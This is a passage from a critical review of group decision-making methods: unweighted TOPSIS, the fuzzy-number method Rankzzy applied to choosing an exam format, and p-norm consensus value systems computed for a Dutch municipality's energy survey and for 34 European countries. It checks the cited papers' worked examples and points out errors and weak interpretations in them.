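These objections weaken the first stage less than the second. A range of scores shows how far a result depends on the weights, which ordinary TOPSIS does not reveal.

Liern and Pérez-Gladish demonstrate it on ten cars, judged by speed, power, space, price and two measures of fuel consumption. An earlier study by Kao put 0.6346 of the weight on speed, 0.3254 on price and 0.01 on each of the other four criteria. These weights rank the Peugeot 104 ZS first, with a closeness of 0.745. When Liern and Pérez-Gladish let every weight vary between 0.01 and 0.75, the Peugeot's closeness ranges from 0.116 to 0.806, and its midpoint of 0.461 is the lowest of the ten. The first ranking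 doesn't show that Kao's weights put the car near the top of its range.

But the midpoints are not very reliable either, because the limits are so wide. The Citroën Dyane's closeness runs from 0.017 to 0.985, so we can conclude little more than that some people would love the car and others would hate it.

Narrower limits can produce firm conclusions. A second example compares six factoring companies (firms that buy other businesses' unpaid invoices) on six financial ratios, each weighted between 0.10 and 0.20. One company, Garanti, never scores above 0.206, while four of its five rivals never score below 0.349. Those four therefore beat Garanti under any weights within the limits, so stakeholders who accept the limits can agree on that. The order of Creditwest and Lider still depends on the weights. Creditwest scores between 0.428 and 0.674, and Lider between 0.503 and 0.589. Lider is ahead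 under the original fixed weights, but Creditwest is ahead if the companies are ranked by the midpoints of their ranges.

If the score ranges of two actions do not overlap, the order of the actions is certain. If the ranges overlap, the order may or may not change with the weights, because one action's best score and the other's worst may come from different weight vectors. Finding out would require comparing the two actions under each weight vector, which the method does not do.

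In a third example, of eight European banks and insurers, Liern and Pérez-Gladish claim somewhat more than their score ranges support. Equileap, which scores companies on gender equality, had ranked the firms on 19 criteria in four groups. Unweighted TOPSIS, with each group's weight between 0.05 and 0.40, gives the same top five as Equileap's ranking and rearranges the bottom three. They conclude that the order would stay almost the same whatever the weights. The top three firms do seem to stay above the bottom four, since their scores never fall below 0.546 and the bottom four's never exceed 0.490. But the fourth firm's score can range from 0.111 to 0.740, and a similar order of midpoints does not show that its position is secure.

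### Cost and later uses

Every action requires two searches through the permitted weights, and López-García concedes that the amount of computation could become a problem with large data sets. López-García also calls for more work on the method's stability, trials with more alternatives and a study of values that directly oppose each other. The paper's only evidence for the agreement weights is the invented example.

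The computation in the first stage looks manageable. Liern and Pérez-Gladish prove that the closeness reduces to a weighted sum of the normalised marks if TOPSIS adds up the gaps instead of taking the straight-line distance, and the normalisation fixes the ideal at 1 and the anti-ideal at 0 for every value. The searches then become linear programmes, which computers solve quickly even when they are large. If the normalisation also uses limits that do not depend on the data, this version avoids rank reversals in the same way as R-TOPSIS.

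Bas, Bolós and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-criteria decision support system to evaluate the effectiveness of training courses*, applied unweighted TOPSIS to 113 courses run by the public employment service of Extremadura in Spain. They compared the working lives of 6,748 people who had completed a course with those of similar people who had not, and scored each course on four criteria. They chose the unweighted method because precise weights are hard to get from experts and bring in the experts' subjective views. Courses in administration and management, in hospitality and tourism, and in community services had positive effects, but the highest-ranked courses were the least in demand.

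That finding is useful for a regional government, and it shows that the method can handle more than three options. However, the courses' scores come from employment records, and the study does not test whether people with different priorities accept the ranking. Other applications have a similar purpose. *Measuring Sustainability with Unweighted TOPSIS* (Vicens-Colom, Holles and Liern, 2021) uses the method to assess sustainable tourism in Spain. *Ranking firms based on their financial and diversity performance* (Bouslah, Liern and colleagues) extends it to several stages, starting from a commercial diversity index. This version can process several decision matrices at once, so it might suit agents who disagree about the marks as well as the weights.

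López-García, Criado and Such (2026), in *Unweighted ranking for value-based decision making with uncertainty*, keep the ranges and extend them to uncertain assessments. They acknowledge that stakeholders may object to the optimisation, and say this is why some researchers go on to extract a single weight vector. They also say that using ranges eliminates the bias of fixed weights. The group no longer has to defend an exact weight for each value, but it still has to defend the limits of each range, and in the three-services example a higher minimum for time was enough to change the winner.

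## Choosing an exam format from teachers' uncertain judgements

The stakeholders who compared the three services disagreed only about weights. Agents often also disagree about the marks, or feel unable to give exact ones. López-García and colleagues' method, Rankzzy, keeps the limits on weights and replaces each mark with a fuzzy number, which covers a range of marks.

In their example, a university wants all its faculties to use the same exam format and has to choose between multiple choice and open answers. It judges the two formats by fairness and cost. Teachers say whether each format is fair, neutral or unfair, and the cost is the time they spend preparing, setting and marking the exam. (Students don't take part in the survey, so their idea of a fair exam has no influence on the result.)

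### A mark in the shape of a trapezoid

Fuzzy numbers come from a theory that Lotfi Zadeh published in 1965, in which something can fit a description to any degree from 0 to 1. A graph for the word "neutral", for example, could have marks from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the degree of fit up the side. The line stays at zero up to a mark of 0.2, climbs steadily to 1 at 0.4, stays flat until 0.6 and falls back to zero at 0.8. A mark of 0.5 therefore fits "neutral" completely, and a mark of 0.3 half fits it. The degree of fit is not a probability or the share of teachers who chose that mark.

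The line and the bottom of the graph enclose a trapezoid, which can be described by four numbers, one for each corner. Here they are (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8). "Unfair" is (0, 0, 0.2, 0.4) and "fair" is (0.6, 0.8, 1, 1). *Strict Uncertainty Analysis with Fuzzy Payoffs and its Application to Portfolio Selection* (Salas-Molina, Dutta and Martínez, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which no number may be smaller than the one before it.

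### From many teachers to one trapezoid

For a value that agents judge in words, Rankzzy multiplies each word's trapezoid by the share of agents who chose that word and adds the results corner by corner. For example, the first corner for multiple choice is 0.07 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.48 × 0 = 0.132. For a measured value, the corners are the minimum, the mean minus one standard deviation, the mean plus one standard deviation, and the maximum. The hours below come from timing 100 teachers.

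| Exam | Hours | Fair / neutral / unfair | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | (2.501, 2.808, 3.208, 3.564) | 7% / 45% / 48% | (0.132, 0.236, 0.436, 0.622) |
| Open answer | (0.846, 1.032, 1.266, 1.465) | 79% / 18% / 3% | (0.510, 0.704, 0.904, 0.946) |

(The paper's printed sum for multiple choice swaps the trapezoids for "fair" and "unfair", but its result is right.)

The formula for measured values doesn't always produce a trapezoid. If nine agents out of ten give an action a 1 and the tenth gives it a 0, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation 0.3. The corners are then (0, 0.6, 1.2, 1), so the third is larger than the fourth and lies outside the scale.

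In the bus example's terms, both formulas average the agents' interpretations. They also assume that all the teachers agree on what "fair" and "neutral" mean. Balinski and Laraki insisted on this common language of grades.

### What the exponent does

Rankzzy combines an action's marks on the values with a weighted power mean, (Σ w × xᵖ)^(1/p), where w is a value's weight, x is the action's mark on that value and p is an exponent that the stakeholders choose. At p = 1 this is the ordinary weighted average, and at p = 0 it is by definition the geometric mean. The table gives the results for two invented exams when all values have equal weight.

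| Marks for fairness and cost | p = −∞ | p = −1 | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

As the exponent rises from one extreme to the other, the ranking goes from counting only an action's worst mark to counting only its best. A low exponent therefore favours the balanced exam, and a high one favours the exam that does very well on one value.

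Economists use the same formula to compare how well off people are. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) applies it to the utilities of groups of people. Setting p = 1 gives the utilitarian measure, and the limit at minus infinity gives the egalitarian one, which depends only on the worst-off group. Exponents below 1 reward a more equal distribution. Rankzzy instead applies the formula to values, after combining the agents' answers into one trapezoid. With p at minus infinity, an exam's score therefore depends only on the value on which it does worst, and the teachers who like the exam least get no special protection.

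### Scoring the two exams

1. Rescale each value so that its lowest corner across all the actions becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The formula is (x − min) / (max − min) if more is better and (max − x) / (max − min) if less is better. (A tiny constant keeps every result above zero.)
2. For each action, find the permitted weights that give the lowest power mean and those that give the highest.
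3. Turn each resulting trapezoid (a, b, c, d) into one number, its length √(a² + b² + c² + d²).
4. Mix the lowest and highest lengths, with equal shares in the example.
5. Rank the actions from the highest score to the lowest.

The weights are also trapezoids. The university wants fairness to dominate, so it puts the weight of fairness between (0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90) and (0.75, 0.80, 0.90, 1.00), and the weight of cost between (0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25) and (0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30). With p = 1, the scores are as follows.

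| Exam | Lowest | Highest | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.945 | 1.091 | 1.018 |
| Open answer | 1.367 | 1.546 | 1.457 |

The open-answer format ranks first. The scores can exceed 1 because a mark of exactly 1, written as (1, 1, 1, 1), has a length of 2.

The search in step 2 contributes very little here. In unweighted TOPSIS each service had its own best and worst weights, because the weights had to add up to 1. The rule for Rankzzy's fuzzy weights is looser: the second corners must add up to at most 1 and the third corners to at least 1. Both the lower limits and the upper limits satisfy it. At p = 1 a larger weight can only raise a score, so both exams get their lowest score from the lower limits and their highest from the upper limits. López-García and colleagues report this and say they expected it. But the example therefore amounts to scoring both exams with two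 fixed sets of weights and averaging the results, although the method was meant to avoid fixed weights.

### The cost column runs the wrong way

The paper rescales costs with the formula for values where more is better, which gives (0.609, 0.722, 0.869, 1.000) for multiple choice and (almost 0, 0.068, 0.155, 0.228) for open answer. Multiple choice takes longer, so the slower exam gets the higher values. The formula for values where less is better gives roughly (0, 0.131, 0.278, 0.391) for multiple choice and (0.772, 0.846, 0.932, 1) for open answer, and the final scores become 0.788 and 1.777.

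The winner stays the same because the university gives cost so little weight. If it swapped the limits for fairness and cost, multiple choice would win under the printed column, even though the teachers judge that exam to be both slower and less fair.

The error is easy to correct, but the example has a larger weakness because its criteria don't conflict. Open answer is ahead at every corner for fairness, and its slowest teacher takes 1.465 hours, while the fastest teacher with multiple choice takes 2.501. No sensible method would choose multiple choice, whatever the weights. To reinforce the case for open answers, López-García and colleagues also vary the exponent from 0 to 2 and the mix in step 4 from fully pessimistic to fully optimistic. Once the error is corrected, that check could not produce another winner.

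If the two exams' hours were swapped, the two values would conflict, because open answers would be fairer but slower. Open answer would still win under the university's limits, by about 1.51 to 1.03, but multiple choice would win by 1.21 to 1.04 if each value had a weight of 0.5. The outcome would then depend on how much fairness is worth in hours of work, which whoever sets the limits must decide. The teachers answer a survey about fairness but are not asked about their priorities. López-García and colleagues expect the decision-makers to agree on the limits by consensus, so a university whose teachers disagree about priorities would first need some other procedure.

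### How disagreement changes a score

Fuzzy numbers have no natural order, as Salas-Molina and colleagues point out, so a method has to adopt one. Rankzzy orders them by the length in step 3, which for measured values can favour an action that divides the agents over one with a higher average rating. Suppose that ten agents rate two actions from 0 to 1 on a single value. Five give the first action a 0 and five give it a 1, which produces the trapezoid (0, 0, 1, 1) with a length of 1.41. All ten give the second action 0.7, and its length is 1.40. The first action ranks higher, although its average rating is only 0.5. Squaring the corners gives the high ones more weight, so a wider spread raises the score.

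For verbal values, however, the width of the trapezoid comes mostly from the vagueness of the words, so it is a poor guide to how far the teachers disagree. If half the teachers call an exam fair and half call it unfair, the result is (0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7). If all of them call it neutral, the result is (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8). The divided teachers produce the narrower trapezoid, as if they were more certain, and a slightly lower score.

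Other orders would treat a divided panel differently. Salas-Molina and colleagues compare fuzzy numbers through the intervals they cover, and give two example orders for ranking intervals. One compares the lower ends first, so it ranks a panel that unanimously gives 0.5 above the panel split between 0 and 1. The other compares the sums of the two ends, which are equal here, and breaks the tie in favour of the wider interval, so it ranks the divided panel higher. Choosing between these orders is as much an ethical question as a technical one, because it means deciding whether controversy should count for or against an action.

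Souissi and Zavadskas (2026), in *SHANURSA*, object more generally to reducing a fuzzy number to one figure, because the lost information can seriously affect a ranking's reliability. In the ten-agent example, a final score of 1.41 could come from near-universal approval at 0.7 or from an even split, and the group would probably want to know which.

### What the theorems guarantee

López-García and colleagues conclude from their theorems that Rankzzy is mathematically consistent in every scenario. One theorem concerns the rescaling, which keeps every mark above zero and no higher than 1. Another shows that the power mean is well defined for every exponent p when the marks are positive. A third shows that an action's score never falls as p rises and always lies between its lowest and highest marks.

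The third theorem relies on a standard inequality for power means, which requires weights that add up to 1. The fuzzy weights don't have to, and the top corners of the university's upper limits add up to 1.30. In the paper's results, the top corner of open answer's highest score is 1.068, above the supposed maximum of 1. That corner would be 1.307 if the exponent p were 0.5 instead of 1, so raising p lowers it. The theorem holds if the weights are ordinary numbers that add up to 1.

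Even where these results hold, they concern each action's score separately. They do not rule out rank reversal, because step 1 takes its extremes from the actions on the list. In the version with exchanged hours and equal weights, multiple choice beat open answer by 1.21 to 1.04. If we add an oral exam that takes 12 hours and receives the same fairness votes as multiple choice, open answer beats multiple choice by 1.60 to 1.27. The oral exam is a worse choice than either of the others, but it stretches the scale for hours so much that the difference between their hours nearly disappears.

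The theorems also do not show whether the method treats the agents fairly, because a score can be well defined and bounded even if a minority of teachers loses every time.

### Tests of speed and similarity

The paper's evaluation uses randomly generated problems. To measure speed, López-García and colleagues ran 50 experiments with p = 1, each starting from two actions and two values and growing to 50 actions and 40 values. The calculation took less than 5 seconds on average with up to 23 values, and 34.19 seconds in the worst case, at the largest size. That is fast enough for a university committee. These times are less informative about other exponents, which make the search harder.

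The second test compared Rankzzy's rankings with those of TOPSIS. Each of 50 experiments began with random marks for five actions on four values. López-García and colleagues added an artificial action somewhere between the ideal and the anti-ideal, with some random noise, and made the marks fuzzy for Rankzzy but not for TOPSIS. The median Kendall's tau was above 0.745 when the exponent p was −1, 0 or 1. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.745 means the two methods order about 87% of pairs of actions the same way. The agreement was weaker for p = 2, which López-García and colleagues attribute to a difference in how the two methods measure distance.

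This is reasonable evidence that making the marks fuzzy doesn't greatly change the ranking. It is weak evidence that the method is good, because TOPSIS has its own flaws, such as rank reversal, and a method that matched it perfectly would share them. López-García and colleagues chose TOPSIS partly because they think it represents the logic of human choice, but the comparison used random numbers, so there was nobody who could say whether a ranking reflected their values.

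Testing that would require people with something at stake. Ishizaka and Siraj (2018), in *Are multi-criteria decision-making tools useful?*, ran such an experiment on three other methods. Participants compared five coffee shops and could win a voucher for the one they rated best, but each was choosing only for themselves. In a trial of Rankzzy at a real university, researchers would also have to ask the teachers who preferred the losing exam whether they could accept the result, and whether they thought the method had taken their answers into account.

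## A consensus value system for a Dutch municipality and for 34 European countries

Rankzzy was tested on random numbers, but the next method starts from real people's answers. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) used it to combine the value systems of 34 European countries. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) repeated this and also applied the method to 795 residents of a Dutch municipality.

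The method returns the consensus value system that has the smallest total distance to all the agents' value systems. It calculates the consensus interpretation and the consensus priorities separately, and doing so can reverse a ranking of actions that every agent shares. A group could then use the consensus value system to rank its actions with TOPSIS or a weighted sum, but Lera-Leri and colleagues do not take this step.

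### Measuring the distance

Write each agent's opinions as a list of numbers, such as its marks for every action on every value. The distance between a possible consensus and the agents is then

U = [ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ × |Tᵢ(j) − S(j)|ᵖ ]^(1/p)

where Tᵢ(j) is entry j on agent i's list, S(j) is the same entry in the consensus, and wᵢ is the agent's weight. The weights can all be 1, or they can follow something like population. The exponent p is at least 1 and sets how much large disagreements count. The consensus is the list S that makes U as small as possible.

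Take five agents with equal weights and a single entry, for which they give 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9.

| Possible consensus | Sum of distances (p = 1) | Sum of squared distances (p = 2) | Largest distance (p = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, the median | 11 | 55 | 7 |
| 3, the mean | 12 | 50 | 6 |
| 4.5, the midpoint of 0 and 9 | 16.5 | 61.25 | 4.5 |

The median is best at p = 1, the mean at p = 2, and the midpoint of the two extremes at p = infinity, where only the largest distance matters. Moving the consensus from 2 to 3 brings it one point closer to two agents and takes it one point further from three, so the sum of distances rises. The sum of squared distances falls, because the agent at 9 is now 6 points away instead of 7, which lowers the sum by 13, while the squares of the other four distances grow by 8 in total. At p = 3 the consensus is about 3.83.

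If the fifth agent claimed 90 instead of 9, the median would stay at 2, but the mean would rise to 19.2 and the midpoint to 45. With high exponents, an agent can therefore shift the result in its favour by exaggerating, unless the scale has limits.

(In Rankzzy, low exponents were the cautious ones. The direction is different here because this formula adds up distances, which are bad, whereas Rankzzy's adds up marks, which are good.)

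The formula comes from work on group decisions. In *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles*, González-Pachón and Romero (2016) derived three ethical principles as special cases of minimising a distance of this kind. Lera-Leri and colleagues adopt two of them, calling p = 1 utilitarian, after Jeremy Bentham, and p = infinity egalitarian, after John Rawls's concern for the worst-off member of society. They leave out the Marxian principle because it often imposes so many constraints that no solution exists.

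They chose this family of distances partly for its ethical interpretation. They also point out that other researchers have studied its social choice properties, such as treating all agents alike (anonymity) and all options alike (neutrality). The family also works with many kinds of input, including rankings, partial rankings and graded comparisons.

### Solving it as a regression

Lera-Leri and colleagues prove that finding the consensus is a regression problem. They stack all the agents' lists into one long column, b, and one identity matrix per agent (a square table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere) into a tall matrix, A. They then multiply each agent's part of A and b by w^(1/p). The consensus is the list x that minimises ‖Ax − b‖ₚ, the p-norm of the errors.

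For the five agents above, A is a column of five ones, b contains their five numbers, and x is a single unknown. For the European judgements in the 2022 paper, A has 272 rows, eight for each country, and x contains eight unknowns.

The problem is a linear programme at p = 1 and p = infinity, and at p = 2 its solution is the weighted average of the agents' lists. For other exponents, Lera-Leri and colleagues use iteratively reweighted least squares. In outline, this algorithm computes a weighted average, resets the weights according to how far each entry lies from that average, and repeats until the answer stops changing. They describe it as the only approach with guaranteed convergence for every p. González-Pachón and Romero could compute a consensus only at p = 1 and p = infinity, so the regression adds the values of p in between.

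The regression has no explanatory variables. Each unknown in x appears only in the rows for its own entry, so for any finite p the problem splits into small independent ones. Europe's consensus on divorce, for example, would stay the same even if every country's opinion on same-sex parenthood changed. This makes the method fast, but it also allows the consensus to combine opinions that no single agent holds together.

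### Energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân

In April and May 2020, 1,376 people took part in an online consultation on the future energy policy of Súdwest-Fryslân, in the north of the Netherlands. Each had 100 points to divide among six options and could write a reason for each option they supported. Of these people, 876 gave at least one reason.

*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) explains how the researchers inferred how much each resident cared about each value, which nobody had asked them directly. Four annotators read the 3,229 written reasons and agreed on a list of 18 values. The researchers kept the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (somebody clearly in charge), cooperation, and self-determination. They then estimated each resident's value system in five steps.

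1. Draw up one starting table for everybody. A value is relevant to an option if at least 20 of the written reasons for that option mention it.
2. Compare the resident's reasons for different options. If they support a municipal lead because of leadership and local generation because of self-determination, remove self-determination from the first option and leadership from the second.
3. Compare the reasons with the ranking so far. If a value that the resident left out ranks above one they mentioned for an option, remove the first value from that option.
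4. Score each value by adding up the resident's points for all the options to which it is relevant, and rank the values by score.
5. Break ties in favour of values that the resident mentioned.

Suppose a resident gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. With the starting table, cost-effectiveness scores 100, nature 70, leadership 60, cooperation 80 and self-determination 30.

The procedure relies more on the reasons people give for their choices than on the points they assign. This follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If so, a value that influenced someone's choice should appear in their explanation.

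Cost-effectiveness starts with a large advantage because it is relevant to all six options in the starting table. It therefore scores 100 for every resident, however they divide their points, and only the later corrections can move it out of first place. When Liscio and colleagues ranked the values from the written reasons alone, leadership came first on average.

To test the estimates, two evaluators read residents' points and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made, or 45%. On those 122, the combined procedure matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as an estimate from points alone, and slightly more often than one from reasons alone. This supports reading the reasons. But the evaluators' frequent disagreement suggests that the "individual value systems" that go into the consensus are fairly uncertain,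 and the residents never had a chance to correct them.

### The residents' priorities

Lera-Leri and colleagues gave all 795 residents equal weight and combined the positions of the five values in the residents' rankings, where 1 is the top position.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
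| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Two values count as tied if their positions differ by no more than 0.05. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tie for first place and the other three values tie for second. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness is first, nature is second and the other three tie for third. At p = infinity, all five values tie.

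We learn very little about the residents from that final tie. For every value, at least one resident ranked it first and at least one ranked it last, so its position is 3, the midpoint of 1 and 5. If 794 residents ranked cost-effectiveness first and one ranked it last, its position would still be 3. A large group will nearly always include someone at each extreme, so we could have predicted the result without running the survey.

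The order at the middle exponents is more informative, but cost-effectiveness's lead comes partly from the starting table. A municipality that relied only on the written reasons might conclude that residents care most about who is in charge.

### The residents' interpretations

A resident's interpretation is a table of 30 cells, one for each pair of a value and an option. A cell contains a 1 if the value is relevant to the option and a 0 if it isn't. At p = 2, the consensus is the average of these tables, which gives the percentage of residents with a 1 in each cell. The table below also shows the average number of points for each option.

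| Option | Points | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | 11.6% | 6.5% | 45.2% | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| 2. Residents do it themselves | 21.72 | 11.6% | 3.9% | 5.4% | 17.7% | 39.6% |
| 3. The market decides | 9.39 | 13.4% | 1.5% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 4. Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | 11.7% | 34.9% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
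| 5. A focus on storage | 12.96 | 12.1% | 3.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| 6. Become a major energy supplier | 4.71 | 7.5% | 6.1% | 0.4% | 4.1% | 2.2% |

These percentages make sense. People who want the municipality to take the lead tend to talk about leadership, and those who want large installations in only a few places tend to talk about the landscape.

The pattern disappears at the other two exponents. At p = 1, each cell takes the majority's answer, and since no percentage reaches 50, all 30 cells become 0. At p = infinity, each cell takes the midpoint of the lowest and highest answers. Every cell has at least one resident with a 0 and one with a 1, so all 30 become 0.5.

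Neither of these tables can help the municipality rank its options. If all six options have identical marks, they tie under a weighted sum whatever the priorities are, and TOPSIS can't compute a closeness because the ideal and the anti-ideal are the same.

The all-zero table seems more likely to mean that most residents didn't mention most values than, as Lera-Leri and colleagues think, that no option promotes any of the values. The percentages in the table add up to about 2.8 ones per resident, and they closely follow how often the annotators found each value in the written reasons. Leadership, for example, appears in 349 of the reasons for the first option, and 45.2% of 795 residents is 359. By contrast, Liscio and colleagues report that their best procedure leaves an average of 15.7 ones out of 30. With an average that high, at least one cell would have a majority of ones, so the consensus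 at p = 1 could not be all zeros.

Residents wrote no reasons for options they gave no points, so not mentioning leadership does not mean they judged the option to lack it. Popular options also collect more reasons, and therefore more ones. With equal weights, adding up the percentages ranks the options 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, which differs from their order by points only in that options 3 and 5 are swapped. So the table may partly be measuring popularity again.

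### Religion, divorce and same-sex parenthood in Europe

The second data set comes from the European Values Study, a long-running survey of what Europeans believe. Lera-Leri and colleagues use it to compare two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, divorce and parenthood by same-sex couples. They stress that the example illustrates the method and is not meant as a realistic picture of European values.

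The agents are countries. A country's priority for religiosity is the share of its citizens who consider religion important in their lives, and its priority for permissiveness is the remaining share. Georgia has the highest priority for religiosity, 0.94, and Czechia the lowest, 0.22. Lera-Leri and colleagues derive a country's interpretation of religiosity from its religious citizens' views on the two actions, on a scale from −1 to 1. They derive its interpretation of permissiveness from the views of its non-religious citizens.

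This coding is rough. Religious Danes' views on divorce score 0.53, so divorce counts as promoting religiosity in Denmark, though the obvious explanation is only that religious Danes accept divorce. Someone who finds religion unimportant also doesn't necessarily care about permissiveness.

The table gives the consensus with countries weighted equally and in proportion to their population. A priority above 0.5 means religiosity leads.

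| Weights | p | Priority of religiosity | Same-sex parenthood, judged by religiosity / permissiveness | Divorce, judged by religiosity / permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.504 | −0.288 / −0.054 | 0.013 / 0.318 |
| Equal | 2 | 0.535 | −0.224 / −0.032 | 0.031 / 0.315 |
| Equal | 3 | 0.548 | −0.200 / −0.029 | 0.029 / 0.280 |
| Population | 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 / 0.187 | 0.123 / 0.503 |
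| Population | 2 | 0.495 | −0.128 / 0.059 | 0.111 / 0.400 |
| Population | 3 | 0.521 | −0.154 / 0.015 | 0.080 / 0.364 |
| Either | ∞ | 0.580 | −0.148 / −0.077 | 0.027 / 0.159 |

With equal weights, religiosity leads at every exponent. With population weights, the leading value depends on the exponent. Permissiveness leads at p = 1 and narrowly at p = 2, because Germany, France and Britain are large and mostly non-religious, but religiosity leads at p = 3.

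At p = infinity the weights don't matter, because w^(1/p) approaches 1 for every country. The consensus priority of 0.58 is the midpoint between the highest figure, Georgia's 0.94, and the lowest, Czechia's 0.22. It would stay the same if the other 32 countries' figures changed, as long as they remained between these two.

With equal weights and p = 1, religiosity's lead is less secure than it looks. Seventeen countries have figures above 0.5 and seventeen have figures below it, so every point between the two middle figures, Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51, is an equally good median. The software happened to stop at 0.504, the reported consensus, but a consensus of 0.49 would have exactly the same total distance and would put permissiveness in the lead.

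At p = 1 with population weights, the method settles each entry separately, and the result is a combination of views that no country holds. A weighted median is normally one agent's own figure, so we can look up where each entry came from. To two decimals, the priority of religiosity is Austria's, and the two judgements of same-sex parenthood are Switzerland's and Portugal's. The first judgement of divorce is Italy's, and the second could be either Britain's or Spain's.

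A further problem at p = infinity is that the consensus is not unique. The formula minimises the largest distance across all the judgements, which occurs where countries disagree most, in non-religious citizens' views of same-sex parenthood. These range from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland, so the consensus on that judgement has to lie near their midpoint. The consensus on the other judgements can vary without increasing the largest distance. For non-religious citizens' views of divorce, for example, it could be anything from about −0.02 to 0.33. This would explain why the 2022 paper gives 0.234 for that entry and the 2024 paper gives 0.159, both correct solutions, although they use the same survey.

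### Choosing the exponent

Lera-Leri and colleagues advise a decision-maker choosing the exponent p to compute the consensus for a range of values and plot how far each consensus is from those at p = 1 and p = infinity. The transition point is the exponent whose consensus is equally far from both. They call the exponents below it the utilitarian zone and those above it the egalitarian zone. Beyond a second point, the limit point, the consensus is practically the same as at p = infinity.

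| Data | Part of the value system | Transition point | Limit point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch residents | Priorities | about 3 | 13 |
| Dutch residents | Interpretations | about 3 | 15 |
| European countries, by population | Priorities | between 2 and 3 | 6 |
| European countries, by population | Interpretations | between 2 and 3 | 7 |

The points depend on the data, so an exponent that counts as utilitarian in one survey may count as egalitarian in another. The same exponent can also fall into different zones for the two halves of one value system. With the European data weighted by population, p = 2.5 is egalitarian for the interpretations and slightly utilitarian for the priorities. A decision-maker who wants both halves to follow the same principle should pick an exponent where the zones overlap, or choose a separate exponent for each half.

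Their second piece of advice is to check what is lost by using a higher exponent. For the Dutch priorities, going from p = 1 to p = infinity reduces the largest gap between a resident's position for a value and the consensus from 3 places to 2. The average gap rises by at most 8%, but the resulting consensus ties all the values. For the Dutch interpretations, the largest gap falls from 1 to 0.5, while the average rises from about 0.09 to 0.5.

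These plots show how much the result depends on p, and anyone who uses the method should draw them. The names of the zones are more doubtful, because a transition point only marks where the consensus is numerically halfway between the results at p = 1 and p = infinity. In the European case with population weights, the priority of religiosity is 0.444 at p = 1 and 0.580 at p = infinity. At the halfway value, 0.512, religiosity already leads. The change from permissiveness to religiosity therefore happens inside the utilitarian zone, so a decision-maker committed to utilitarianism could still choose either answer.

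A decision-maker can also see the results in the plots before choosing the exponent p, and so can pick the value that gives the result they want. Agreeing on p before seeing the plots would be safer. Lera-Leri and colleagues would like a later version to let each agent choose its own exponent.

### Bentham, Rawls and distance

The formula measures how far an agent's stated opinions are from the consensus. Calling p an ethical principle makes the choice of p sound like one between moral theories. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) associates p = 1 with Bentham and "maximum freedom of the individuals", and p = infinity with Rawls and maximum fairness. But Bentham wanted to maximise happiness and Rawls was concerned with how the worst-off people live, and the formula contains no information about either.

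The people with the most unusual values may well not be the worst off. Georgians are the most religious people in Europe, but that does not make them the worst off. In Súdwest-Fryslân, a poor resident who struggles with energy bills may have ordinary opinions about energy policy, which have no influence at p = infinity, while a rich resident with an unusual opinion could have a great deal of influence.

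One could reply that in a decision about values, having to live under somebody else's values is itself the loss, and distance is a fair measure of it. This seems reasonable, but the choice of p then depends on how fast the loss grows with distance. If the loss is proportional to distance, a utilitarian should choose p = 1. If people barely notice small gaps and strongly resent large ones, so that the loss grows with the square of the distance, a utilitarian should choose p = 2. We cannot tell from Bentham's principle alone which exponent is right. In the European example, the priority of religiosity is 0.444 with p = 1 and 0.495 with p = 2.

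Even researchers who use the labels apply them loosely. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) define an agent's utility as the negative of a weighted sum of squared distances, then maximise the total across agents. They write that their solutions "could be considered an egalitarian solution", although maximising total utility is a utilitarian approach.

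They also measured the Dutch residents' utilities under the earlier method. The consensus at p = 1 produced the widest range of utilities of all the methods compared, including some very low ones. At p = infinity, the utilities for the residents' interpretations lay in a narrow band from −12.33 to −8, although most residents did less well than under the newer method. The residents end up more equal, which supports the egalitarian label in one sense, but the equality is strange because a table full of 0.5s is wrong by the same amount in every cell for everybody.

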